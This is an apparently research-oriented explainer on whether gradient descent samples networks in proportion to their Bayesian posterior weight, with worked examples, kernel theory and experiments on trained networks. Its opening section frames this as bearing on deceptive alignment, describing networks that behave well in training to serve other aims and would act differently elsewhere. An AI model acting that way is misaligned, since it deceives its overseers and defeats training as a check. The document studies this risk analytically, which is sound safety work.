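# Does gradient descent sample networks in proportion to their Bayesian posterior weight? The experiments and what they imply for deceptive networks

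## What it would mean for training to sample from a posterior

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so a vast number of weight settings fit the examples perfectly, and these settings can disagree about almost any input outside the training set. Deep learning theorists have long puzzled over which of these settings training reaches. One proposed answer borrows from Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Under this proposal, training produces each possible behaviour about as often as one would find it by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the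 data.

The answer matters for the dispute in AI safety over whether training is likely to produce deceptive networks. A deceptive network behaves well in training because doing so serves other aims, and it would behave differently elsewhere. On the training data it behaves just like a network with no such aims, so Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the data cannot distinguish the two, and that the outcome depends on whatever else makes training favour one good fit over another. Some people argue that most networks that fit the data are deceptive and that training will therefore probably produce one. This assumes that training picks networks by their share of weight space, or by some other measure on which deceptive ones are the majority. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) says the simplest version of the argument assumes that training works like a uniform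 draw over the individual models that perform well, and doubts that this is a good approximation. The deceptive networks' share of weight space predicts the result if training samples in proportion to it, but otherwise predicts very little by itself.

### Weights, functions and two probability distributions

θ denotes the full list of a network's weights. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs at θ fit the training set S. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss by taking small steps down its gradient, computing each step on a random batch of examples. SGD here includes variants such as Adam, which rescale the steps.

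Different weights θ can produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes θ but leaves every output the same. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) therefore distinguish the weights from the function f, the input-output behaviour they produce. The parameter-function map M takes each θ to its function, and many values of θ map to the same f.

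It is impossible to list a network's outputs on every possible image, so most experiments reduce f to its labels on a small, fixed test set. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) typically uses 100 test inputs with two possible labels each, which leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, distinguishable functions among the networks that fit the training data. Two networks that agree on all 100 inputs count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs.

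The function prior is the probability that random weights compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 where the weights θ compute f and 0 elsewhere. Training draws its starting weights from the initialisation distribution p(θ), usually a Gaussian. Because weight space has infinite volume, we need the density p(θ) to define a "share of weight space".

These shares can be very unequal. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, for which 2^128 functions exist, drew up to 10^10 random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The counts fit a simple curve in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. If this holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The most common function then gets about 1 per cent of the draws, whereas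 an equal split would give it a fraction of about 3 × 10^-39. The common functions were also simple, meaning that they have short descriptions. Counting functions can therefore give completely different forecasts from measuring their shares of weight space, so anyone who argues that "most" networks have some property has to specify which measure they are using.

Bayes' rule then brings in the training set:

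P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

The left-hand side is the function posterior. P(S|f) is the likelihood, which measures how well f accounts for the data, and P(S) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The experiments use two kinds of likelihood. The 0-1 likelihood is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. P(S) is then the summed prior of all the functions that fit the data. The posterior is zero for functions that don't fit, and for those that do, it is the prior divided by P(S). Data can therefore rule out functions but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. If f has twice the prior of g and both fit, f also has twice the posterior.

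A graded likelihood falls smoothly as the loss rises, as with squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification, which penalises low confidence in the correct label). Confidence depends on the weights, so two weight settings that produce the same labels can have different likelihoods. Finding the posterior of f requires summing prior times likelihood over all the weights that compute f. The "Bayesian posterior" of a network can therefore mean several different things, and a comparison with training has to specify which one it uses.

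The 0-1 posterior has a direct physical reading. Draw weights from p(θ), check them against the training set, throw them away if they make a mistake, and repeat until a draw succeeds. This procedure, guess and check, samples exactly from P_B(f|S). It is hopelessly slow for anything large, and real training does something else, which the training distribution describes:

P_SGD(f|S) = average over θ₀ and b of 1[M(A(θ₀, b, S)) = f]

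Here θ₀ is the random starting point, b is the random order of batches, and A is the whole training procedure, including the rule for when to stop. P_SGD is the fraction of training runs that end at f. Mingard and colleagues describe it as the size of a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. P_B instead measures the set of weights that already compute f. The definitions don't imply that these two sets are equal in size.

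Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples networks nearly in proportion to their posterior weight, writing that it "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Mingard and colleagues set out to measure how close the match is. Hubinger sees their measurements as evidence that the path gradient descent takes mostly does not matter, and he leans slightly towards that view overall. Carlsmith considers them weak evidence and guesses that the path does matter.

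### An exact example with two weights

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how the two distributions differ. The network is a single unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no bias term. For an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs + if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and − if not. There are three inputs, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ determine the three labels. We write a function as its labels in that order. The training set has one example, "(1,0) is +", and the other two inputs are the test set. Both weights start as independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

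The posterior comes first. A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, so the angle of the point (w₁, w₂) is uniform over 360 degrees, and the labels depend on nothing but that angle. Measured from the w₁ axis, the functions that fit the training example occupy these wedges:

- +++ needs both weights positive, which means 0 to 90 degrees and a prior of 1/4.
- +−+ needs w₂ negative but smaller in size than w₁, which means −45 to 0 degrees and a prior of 1/8.
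- +−− needs w₂ negative and larger in size than w₁, which means −90 to −45 degrees and a prior of 1/8.

Their mirror images fill the other half of the plane, where w₁ is negative and the network misclassifies the training example. (The patterns ++− and −−+ cannot occur, since two numbers with the same sign have a sum with that sign.) The 0-1 likelihood gives that half zero weight. Dividing the remaining prior probabilities by P(S) = 1/2 gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Weighting the three functions equally would have given each 1/3.

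Suppose we now train the unit on this one example by gradient descent. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is log(1 + e^(−w₁)). Its slope in w₁ is −1/(1 + e^(w₁)), which is always negative, and its slope in w₂ is zero. Every step therefore raises w₁ and leaves w₂ at its initial value.

Suppose the steps are tiny and training stops the moment the example comes out right. Half of all runs start with w₁ positive. They stop at once, and their weights are still a random draw from the right half of the plane, so they split 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 like the posterior. The other half start with w₁ negative and slide sideways until w₁ is barely above zero. If w₂ is positive, such a run ends at +++. If w₂ is negative, it outweighs the minute w₁ and the run ends at +−−. These runs split 1/2, 0, 1/2. Averaging the two halves gives

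- +++: ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2
- +−+: ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8
- +−−: ½ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8

The function +−− occupies a 45-degree wedge, but every run that starts in the lower-left quadrant also ends there, so its basin spans 135 degrees. The basin of +−+ is just its own 45-degree wedge. With larger steps, w₁ would overshoot zero, and some runs with a small negative w₂ would end in +−+ instead.

If training instead never stops, w₁ keeps growing because the slope never reaches zero, and it eventually exceeds the size of any fixed w₂. From then on, (1,1) is labelled +. Runs end at +++ if w₂ is positive and at +−+ if it is negative, with half in each group and none left at +−−.

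| Function | 0-1 posterior | Stop at first fit | Train without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +−+ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| +−− | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The switch from +−− to +−+ can take a long time. If we measure training time as step size multiplied by number of steps, w₁ + e^(w₁) grows by exactly one per unit of time in the limit of tiny steps. A run that has just reached w₁ = 0 changes function after 2.7 units if w₂ = −1, 8.4 units if w₂ = −2, and 22.1 units if w₂ = −3.

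This drift is an instance of a general theorem. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary through the origin can separate. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of training time t, while their direction turns towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training example. In the two-weight unit that direction is (1,0). It puts (1,1) clearly on the + side and leaves (0,1) exactly on the boundary, so the starting value of w₂ still decides the label of (0,1) at the end. For almost all datasets, the distance to the final direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t, so the classifier can keep changing long after the loss is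 close to zero. Soudry and colleagues add that this limiting direction is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, for example, has a different bias.

All three functions in the table label the whole training set correctly, so they have the same 0-1 likelihood. Their posterior values do not depend on how long training runs. But longer training alone takes +−− from 3/8 to 0, because a larger margin still lowers the loss after the label is right.

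As training continues past the first fit, the probability of +−− falls continuously from 3/8 to 0, while the probability of +++ stays at 1/2. About one unit of time after the first fit, the probability of +−− passes through 1/4, and the training distribution equals the posterior exactly. An experimenter who happened to stop then would see perfect agreement by coincidence. Agreement is better evidence if it survives a change in the stopping rule, and Mingard and colleagues tested this. Most of their runs stop after the first full pass through the data with no training errors, but they continued some for 64 error-free passes. For the optimiser they compared both ways (Adagrad, with a squared-error loss), the match with the posterior was very similar. The two-weight unit proves that training time can matter, but it may not matter much in every network.

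The example also shows that the choice of test set can hide the gap entirely. If (0,1) were the only test input, each label would have probability 1/2 under the posterior and under both stopping rules.

### Three kinds of agreement

People who say that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often cited to support another.

The strongest claim is that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S) for each individual function. Arguments about deception depend on something like this because they concern how probability is divided between deceptive and harmless networks, which can have the same test accuracy. Mingard and colleagues tested the claim by counting how often each function appeared. For a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten on the functions that appeared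 often enough to be counted.

A weaker claim is that SGD and the posterior have similar average test error. In the same experiment, the mean error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. But quite different distributions can have mean errors this close. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its mean error was 1.69 per cent, closer to the posterior's than SGD's was, yet functions that made up 22.5 per cent of the posterior's probability never appeared in ten million draws from the kernel.

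The volume hypothesis is also about average error. It claims that trained networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that it makes similar predictions to the Bayesian-sampling claim, since the usual initialisation distributions are uniform or Gaussian. But the volume hypothesis differs because it pools all functions of equal accuracy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, also group networks by accuracy. They estimated how much of weight space lies at each combination of training and test accuracy, for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. With 30 training digits, a typical random network that fits them scored 28.5 per cent on the test set, against 58.7 per cent for one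 trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The shrinking gap is good evidence about accuracy, but it would look the same whether or not random sampling and training favoured the same functions within each level of accuracy.

The remaining claim concerns averaged predictions. Bayesian practitioners rarely use one network drawn from the posterior. They average the predictions of many:

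p(y|x,S) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|S) dθ

where p(θ|S) is the posterior over weights, normally with a graded likelihood. One can then ask whether this average matches the predictions of trained networks. For plain + and − labels, the average records how often each input gets a + and discards which labels occur together. Imagine two test inputs and one distribution that puts half its probability on ++ and half on −−. Another puts half on +− and half on −+. Both label each input + exactly half the time, so their averaged predictions are identical, and so is their mean error whatever the true labels are. They have no function in common. Agreement function by function guarantees the other two kinds, at least for such plain labels, but neither of those guarantees it.

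Averaging tends to improve predictions, which also complicates comparisons between a Bayesian average and a single trained network. In the two-weight example, a single draw from the posterior labels (1,1) as − a quarter of the time, while a majority vote over many draws always gives +. If + is correct, the vote is right even though a quarter of the networks are wrong. So a Bayesian average may beat a single trained network even when its members are individually no better than that network.

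Two well-known papers disagree about whether averaging predictions over the posterior works better than using a single network trained with SGD. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2020) found that the average predicted worse on one image task and one task of classifying film reviews. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran a far more compute-intensive sampler on closely related versions of both tasks and found that the average predicted better. It also beat an ensemble of separately trained networks, which is a fairer comparison because the ensemble benefits from averaging too, and the ensemble's predictions remained distinct from the posterior's. These results are evidence of a real difference between trained networks and this posterior, but they don't show which functions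 account for it or how much probability each of them gains or loses.

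## When gradient descent is a posterior sampler and when it is not

In a few idealised cases, we can calculate exactly which distribution over networks training produces. It is a Bayesian posterior in some of these cases and provably not in others. A posterior spreads its probability over many networks, so a training procedure can only sample from a posterior if it involves randomness. In gradient descent, the randomness comes from the starting weights and from noise during training.

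### Gradient descent with equal noise in every direction

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step:

new θ = θ − η ∇C(θ) + √(2Tη) ξ

Here η is the step size, ∇C is the gradient of a cost C, ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight, and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights settle into the density

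p(θ) ∝ exp(−C(θ)/T)

We can see why by imagining many copies of the network training at once, with density p. The gradient carries copies downhill at a rate proportional to p times the slope of C. The noise carries copies from crowded regions to emptier ones at a rate proportional to T times the slope of p. The density stops changing when these two flows cancel everywhere, which requires T dp/dθ = −p dC/dθ. The solution is proportional to exp(−C/T). Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, T is the same in every weight's equation, so this one density solves them all.

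This density is a Bayesian posterior if C is the negative log-likelihood of the training set plus |θ|²/(2σ²). The second term is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. At T = 1, exp(−C) is then the likelihood times a Gaussian prior with variance σ². The likelihood must be graded, because a 0-1 likelihood has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

The formula no longer contains the starting weights, and the prior comes entirely from weight decay. Without weight decay, only noise would move the weight w₂ in the two-weight unit from the previous section, so w₂ would wander ever further from zero and never settle.

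Smith and Le (2017) show in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this makes the chance of finding the weights in the bowl around a given minimum proportional to the posterior's integral over that bowl, so width matters as well as depth. Near a minimum, the density's width in a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/√h. If two minima are equally deep but one is four times as sharply curved in each of ten directions, the flatter one is twice as wide in each of those directions and gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the probability.

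Langevin dynamics is therefore a true posterior sampler, but only after it has had time to move between bowls in the right proportions. The time it needs to cross a barrier of height ΔC grows roughly as exp(ΔC/T). C is a sum over the training set, so small increases in the loss on each example add up. If every route between two bowls raises the average loss by 0.01 on 50,000 examples, then ΔC is 500, and at T = 1 the wait is on the order of e^500, or 10^217, time units. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose accept that Langevin training samples the posterior in principle, but only if it runs for an unrealistically long time. They think real training probably doesn't sample the posterior in this strict sense.

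### The noise in ordinary SGD

SGD has noise of its own, because a random batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient. Smith and Le worked out how strong it is. For learning rate ε, N training examples and batches of B examples, the noise scale is

g = ε(N/B − 1) ≈ εN/B

With momentum m, which carries over part of each step into the next, g is about εN/(B(1 − m)). If the gradients of single examples varied equally in all directions, with the same variance s² everywhere in weight space, SGD with small steps would be Langevin dynamics at temperature T = gs²/2. Raising the learning rate would raise T, and enlarging the batch would lower it, down to T = 0 when the batch is the whole training set. Only particular combinations of settings would give T = 1, the temperature of the Bayesian posterior.

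Smith and Le tested the formula on a network with 800 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, as expected if g controls the result. This is good evidence that g measures the strength of the noise, but not that SGD settles into a Langevin density, because the derivation of g holds for noise of any shape.

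Smith and Le acknowledge that batch noise is unequal across directions and changes as the weights move. Scherlis and Belrose add that it is stronger in steeply curved directions. Citing Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, they say that with such noise the final density of the weights no longer follows the loss.

A bowl-shaped loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other shows the effect. In a direction with curvature h and noise of strength D (which takes the role of T), the weights settle with variance D/h. If D = 1 in both directions, the variances are 1 and 0.01, as the posterior requires. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, D is 1 in the shallow direction and 100 in the steep one. Both variances then equal 1, although the posterior's standard deviation is ten times smaller in the steep direction.

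Networks that fit their data perfectly raise a further difficulty. With squared error, an example's gradient is zero when the network's output equals the target. Once this is true of every example, every batch's gradient is also zero, so the noise vanishes. The run stops at the first such point and never reaches the others, so an argument about where it would settle in the long run does not apply.

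*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses trained networks by assuming Langevin training run to equilibrium, which it describes as a naive approximation of SGD. Results that rest on this assumption describe the posterior by construction, so they can't be evidence that SGD reaches it.

Batch noise also probably doesn't explain whatever agreement exists. Mingard and colleagues note that plain gradient descent, which has no batch noise, generalises nearly as well as SGD when it can be made to converge. They stop most of their own runs at the first error-free pass through the data, long before any equilibrium. If such runs resemble posterior samples, the randomness most likely comes from the starting weights.

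### Linear regression from a random start

In one case, each run of gradient descent ends at an exact posterior sample, with no randomness beyond the starting weights. The model is linear, and its weights are drawn from the prior before gradient descent fits them to the data. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani (2017) called this method sample-then-optimise in a paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

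This is because a linear model with weights w outputs w·x for the input x, so the gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the training inputs. Gradient descent can therefore move w only within the directions those inputs span. Training adjusts the part of the starting weights inside that span until every output matches its target, and leaves the part at right angles to the span unchanged.

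If we condition the Gaussian prior on the same data, assuming exact targets, the targets fix only the inside part. The prior has equal variance in all directions, so the two parts are independent and the rest keeps its prior distribution. Gradient descent and conditioning therefore give the same fixed part and the same Gaussian distribution over the rest.

The two-weight unit makes a convenient check. Its training input is again (1,0), but we now ask for an output of exactly 1 and use squared error. Gradient descent takes w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value, a Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior sets w₁ = 1 and gives w₂ that same Gaussian. The labels on (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) now depend only on w₂:

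- +++ needs w₂ above 0, with probability 0.50.
- +−+ needs w₂ between −1 and 0, with probability 0.34.
- +−− needs w₂ below −1, with probability 0.16.

The 0-1 posterior for the same unit gave 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The prior and the training input are unchanged, but the 0-1 likelihood is 1 for every positive w₁. About 68 per cent of those values are below 1, where a smaller negative w₂ is enough to flip the label of (1,1). Gradient descent therefore samples one posterior of this unit exactly, but its samples differ clearly from the 0-1 posterior.

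Besides linearity, the result requires squared error, training to convergence and noise-free targets. Under logistic loss, the same unit kept drifting indefinitely. Stopping early also breaks the result. After time t, w₁ has mean 1 − e^(−t) and variance e^(−2t), whereas a posterior that allows for noise in the target and has the same mean would have variance e^(−t). When the mean has reached 0.9, the trained weights have a variance of 0.01 and the posterior has 0.1, so a run that stops early is not a sample from any such posterior. For noisy targets, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes a known remedy that ordinary training doesn't include: adding fresh noise to the targets in each run and penalising distance from the starting weights.

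The last condition is that the step sizes match the prior. Suppose w₂ starts with four times the variance of w₁ and the training input is (1,1). Bayesian conditioning changes the weights in proportion to their prior variances, so w₂ changes four times as much as w₁, while gradient descent changes both equally. A learning rate four times as large for w₂ would make the two agree. Deep networks have this kind of mismatch, which the theory of very wide networks makes precise.

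### Very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) proves that as a network's layers become wider, each weight moves so little in training that the outputs become linear in the changes to the weights, though they remain non-linear in the inputs. The result of training then depends on two kernels, which are functions of a pair of inputs.

The first kernel, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs on x and x′ across random starting weights. In the infinitely wide limit, the starting outputs are jointly Gaussian with this covariance. This distribution is the prior, and it is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). The second kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), measures how much a gradient step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′, and so describes how training generalises from one input to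 another.

For a single training input x with target y, the output on a test input x′ after full training with squared error is

f(x′) = f₀(x′) + [Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x)] (y − f₀(x))

where f₀ is the network before training. An exact sample from the NNGP posterior obeys the same formula with K in place of Θ. The two agree when the kernels are proportional to each other.

They do agree if only the last layer is trained, because the earlier layers then act as fixed random features, the model is linear in its trained weights, and Θ equals K. Lee and colleagues showed that such a network converges to a sample from the NNGP posterior, so training it is a case of sample-then-optimise.

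If all layers train, Θ gains extra terms from the earlier layers. The outputs are still Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues show that in general they are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. One exception is a network with no biases whose units pass their input on unchanged, for which the kernels are proportional. According to He and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the earlier layers contribute to how the outputs change during training, but the starting outputs lack the corresponding variance.

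The difference can be calculated for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs), no biases and the theory's usual scaling of weights. If x and x′ have length 1 and are at right angles, standard formulas give K(x′, x)/K(x, x) = 1/π, or 0.32, and Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x) = 1/(2π), or 0.16. Training the output on x to 1 therefore moves the average output on x′ to 0.16, half the posterior's 0.32. The variance is 0.92 after training and 0.90 under the posterior, so the chance that x′ gets the label + is 57 per cent and 63 per cent respectively.

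A gap of six percentage points on one label can produce a much larger gap in the probability of a function, because that is a joint probability over all its labels. If a hundred independent test labels each had these probabilities, the all-plus function would be about 60,000 times as likely under the posterior as after training. Real test labels are far from independent, so this only illustrates how quickly small differences multiply.

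He and colleagues also restore a Bayesian reading by adding to each network a random function with covariance Θ − K, which stays fixed during training. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network is then an exact posterior sample. But the prior now has covariance Θ, so it is no longer the distribution of networks at initialisation. The method is useful, but it does not remove the disagreement with the original function posterior.

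### Networks whose features change

The theory so far covers networks whose internal features stay almost fixed. Networks in practical use learn new features, and for them the NNGP can approximate even the Bayesian posterior poorly. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studied two-layer networks trained by Langevin dynamics on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few chosen input bits is even or odd. These networks began to learn the target abruptly once the training set reached a critical size, while the NNGP improved only smoothly as the set grew. So when a trained network differs from the NNGP, the cause may be the infinite-width approximation, and gradient descent may still match the posterior of the actual finite network.

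Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, compared the Bayesian and gradient-descent limits of networks whose features change during training. They derived both limits from one equation, gradient descent with weight decay and Langevin noise. If the noise stays on and training time goes to infinity before width does, the result is the Bayesian prediction. If the noise is switched off first, and width then goes to infinity before training time does, the result is the prediction of ordinary gradient descent with weight decay.

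In both results, the network predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a kernel that has adapted to the data. The Bayesian kernel compares the final layer's features, while the gradient-descent kernel compares the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights. This is the same difference as between K and Θ, so feature learning does not remove it.

Weight decay also matters, because it makes the influence of the starting weights die away exponentially, so that the prediction settles into the kernel form. Without it, that influence persists to the end of training. Lauditi and colleagues confirmed this with two-layer networks of width 5,000 trained on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The formula matched the network trained with weight decay but not the one trained without it.

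The two-weight unit shows why even a small amount of weight decay matters. Suppose we add a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²)/2 to its squared error. Then w₂ shrinks as e^(−λt), so it tends to zero however small λ is, and the unit ends at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. As λ goes to zero, this endpoint approaches the single point (1, 0). But if λ is zero from the beginning, w₂ keeps its random starting value. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies a richer case, networks with quadratic units. It finds that gradient descent at long times matches the zero-temperature limit of Langevin dynamics, but the small-penalty limit is not expected to match training without a penalty.

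"Low noise" can therefore mean two different limits. Göring and colleagues give the prior variance of Langevin training as T/γ, where γ is the strength of weight decay. If T falls while γ stays fixed, the prior narrows along with the likelihood. In the two-weight unit, all the probability then gathers at the minimum of the penalised error, where w₂ is 0 and w₁ is slightly below 1. If γ falls in proportion to T, the prior keeps its width and w₂ stays Gaussian. Only this second limit gives the noise-free posterior that sample-then-optimise reproduces.

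Training and the posterior can still agree on coarser properties. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived the posterior for a one-layer attention network whose task was to copy the previous token in a sequence. Language models use attention to combine information across positions in a text. At about 300 training sequences, the most probable attention pattern jumped from spreading attention evenly to copying. They confirmed this transition both by Bayesian sampling and by ordinary training with Adam. The training paths did not follow the slope of the posterior over attention patterns, because the optimiser moves in the space of weights. Training and the posterior therefore agreed on how much data the network needs before it copies, which is a much weaker result than agreement on the probability of each function.

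### Inside a basin and between basins

Scherlis and Belrose use a simple example to distinguish two ways training could match a posterior. The loss is a quadratic bowl, the starting weights are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and gradient descent runs without noise. In a direction with curvature h, the distance from the bottom shrinks as e^(−ht), so the standard deviation of the weights after time t is also e^(−ht).

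Let the curvatures be 1 and 10. At t = 1, the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 8,100. The density exp(−loss) has standard deviations of 1 and 0.32, a ratio of about 3.2. The trained weights are far too concentrated in the steep direction, and the distortion grows exponentially with time, so the ratio reaches about 66 million at t = 2.

This rules out a match at the level of individual weight settings, but the mismatch may not matter for functions. If every point near the bottom of the bowl produces the same labels, how probability is spread inside the bowl does not affect the function posterior. Whether training matches that posterior then depends on how often it enters this bowl rather than another. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that the total probability training assigns to a low-loss region is proportional to the region's share of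 the starting distribution. The quadratic example has only one bowl, so it neither supports nor contradicts this hypothesis.

They also give an exact way to divide up the result. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and volume is the region's probability under the starting distribution. The density ratio is P(A)/P(B) divided by the ratio of the two volumes. It measures how much training has concentrated probability in A compared with B, so it is 1 before training. Scherlis and Belrose consider it reasonable that, for suitable choices of A and B, the volume term stays larger than the density ratio throughout training.

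In the original two-weight unit, trained with the logistic loss and stopped at the first fit, the functions +++ and +−− have starting probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, so the volume ratio is 2. Training found them with probabilities 1/2 and 3/8, a ratio of 4/3, which leaves a density ratio of 2/3. The volume ratio is further from 1 than the density ratio, so it correctly predicts which function is more common. When the volumes are close, the density ratio determines which function is more common. For example, +−− and +−+ have equal volumes, but training found +−− three times as often.

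### Do basins of attraction track volumes?

Mingard and colleagues give a reason to expect the volume term to dominate in real networks. They argue that if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, they would expect functions with larger volumes to have larger basins of attraction, despite all the other influences on training. They acknowledge that there is no general reason for a function's basin of attraction to be proportional to its volume under an arbitrary learning algorithm.

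The argument becomes easier to test if we write

log P_SGD(f|S) = log P_B(f|S) + log c(f)

where c(f) is the factor by which training over- or under-produces f relative to the posterior. The two distributions will be strongly correlated if log c(f) varies much less than log P_B(f|S). A wide range of volumes makes this easier to satisfy, but it puts no limit on c(f).

Gradient descent can fail to sample from the posterior even when only one weight is trainable. Suppose w₂ is fixed at −5, and w₁ is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and then trained with the logistic loss on the example "(1,0) is +". The only test input, (1,1), is classified as + only if w₁ exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 6 × 10^-7 under the 0-1 posterior. Yet training keeps increasing w₁. If w₁ starts at zero, it passes 5 after about 152 units of time, and by 160 units almost every run classifies (1,1) as +.

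If training stops at the first fit, the same example supports the heuristic. Runs that start below zero stop just above it, so only runs that start above 5 give the rare function. This happens with probability 3 × 10^-7, half the posterior value. The heuristic therefore depends on training not continuing to push towards rare functions for long after it fits the labels. Mingard and colleagues trained for 64 extra error-free passes, and their results suggest that this push was weak in the network they tested, but don't rule out a large effect from much longer training.

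Mingard and colleagues compare their proposal with a finding from evolutionary biology called the "arrival of the frequent". Some RNA shapes arise from vastly more genetic sequences than others. Simulated evolution reaches shapes with a probability roughly proportional to how often random sequences produce them, and shapes found in nature show the same pattern. A search by mutation will probably find common shapes first, without needing to reach equilibrium. Training that stops as soon as the network fits the data resembles this search more than it resembles Langevin dynamics.

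But gradient steps are directed, unlike mutations, so the analogy holds only if the steps that fit the training data have nearly random effects on everything else. In linear regression, the steps meet a sufficient condition for this, because they don't change the part of the weights that the data leave undetermined, and their correction to the rest agrees with Bayesian conditioning. When all layers of a wide network are trained, each step changes the test outputs systematically, through Θ, and the change differs from the one Bayesian conditioning would make. The analogy gives a reason why common functions should tend to appear first, but it doesn't give an estimate of how far gradient descent departs from the posterior.

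Mingard and colleagues tested one prediction of the heuristic, that the match between training and the posterior should weaken when volumes are less unequal. They gave random labels to 20 per cent of a training set of handwritten digits, which made the posterior less concentrated on a few functions. Training still found functions that held 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3 per cent of training runs ended on a function that the posterior samples also produced. Mean test error was 5.80 per cent for the posterior and 13.4 per cent for the trained networks.

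This is what the heuristic predicts, but random labels are also harder to fit and probably change the path of training, so c(f) may have become more variable too. c(f) could also vary widely in large networks. In a network with a million weights, a bias of 10 per cent per direction would multiply to a factor of about 10^41,000 if it always pointed the same way. c(f) could then vary by as many orders of magnitude as the volumes do, and we can't determine from volume alone which varies more.

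## Counting the functions that repeated training runs find

We can measure how far training departs from the posterior by training the same network many thousands of times from fresh random weights and counting how often each function comes out. We then compare those counts with the function posterior for the same network and data. The counting is simple but takes a lot of compute. Estimating the posterior is harder, and most of the doubts about these experiments concern that estimate.

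### Networks with seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison on the small network whose very unequal function prior they had already measured. It has two hidden layers of 40 units, and a function is a string of 128 labels, one for each possible input. They measured a function's complexity by how well the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which looks for repeated patterns, compresses this string. The tendency of common functions to be simple is known as simplicity bias, and it fits an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

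P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Under the bound, complex functions must be rare, though simple functions can be rare too. A network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy the bound, so the bound does not prove that a network is biased, and the evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

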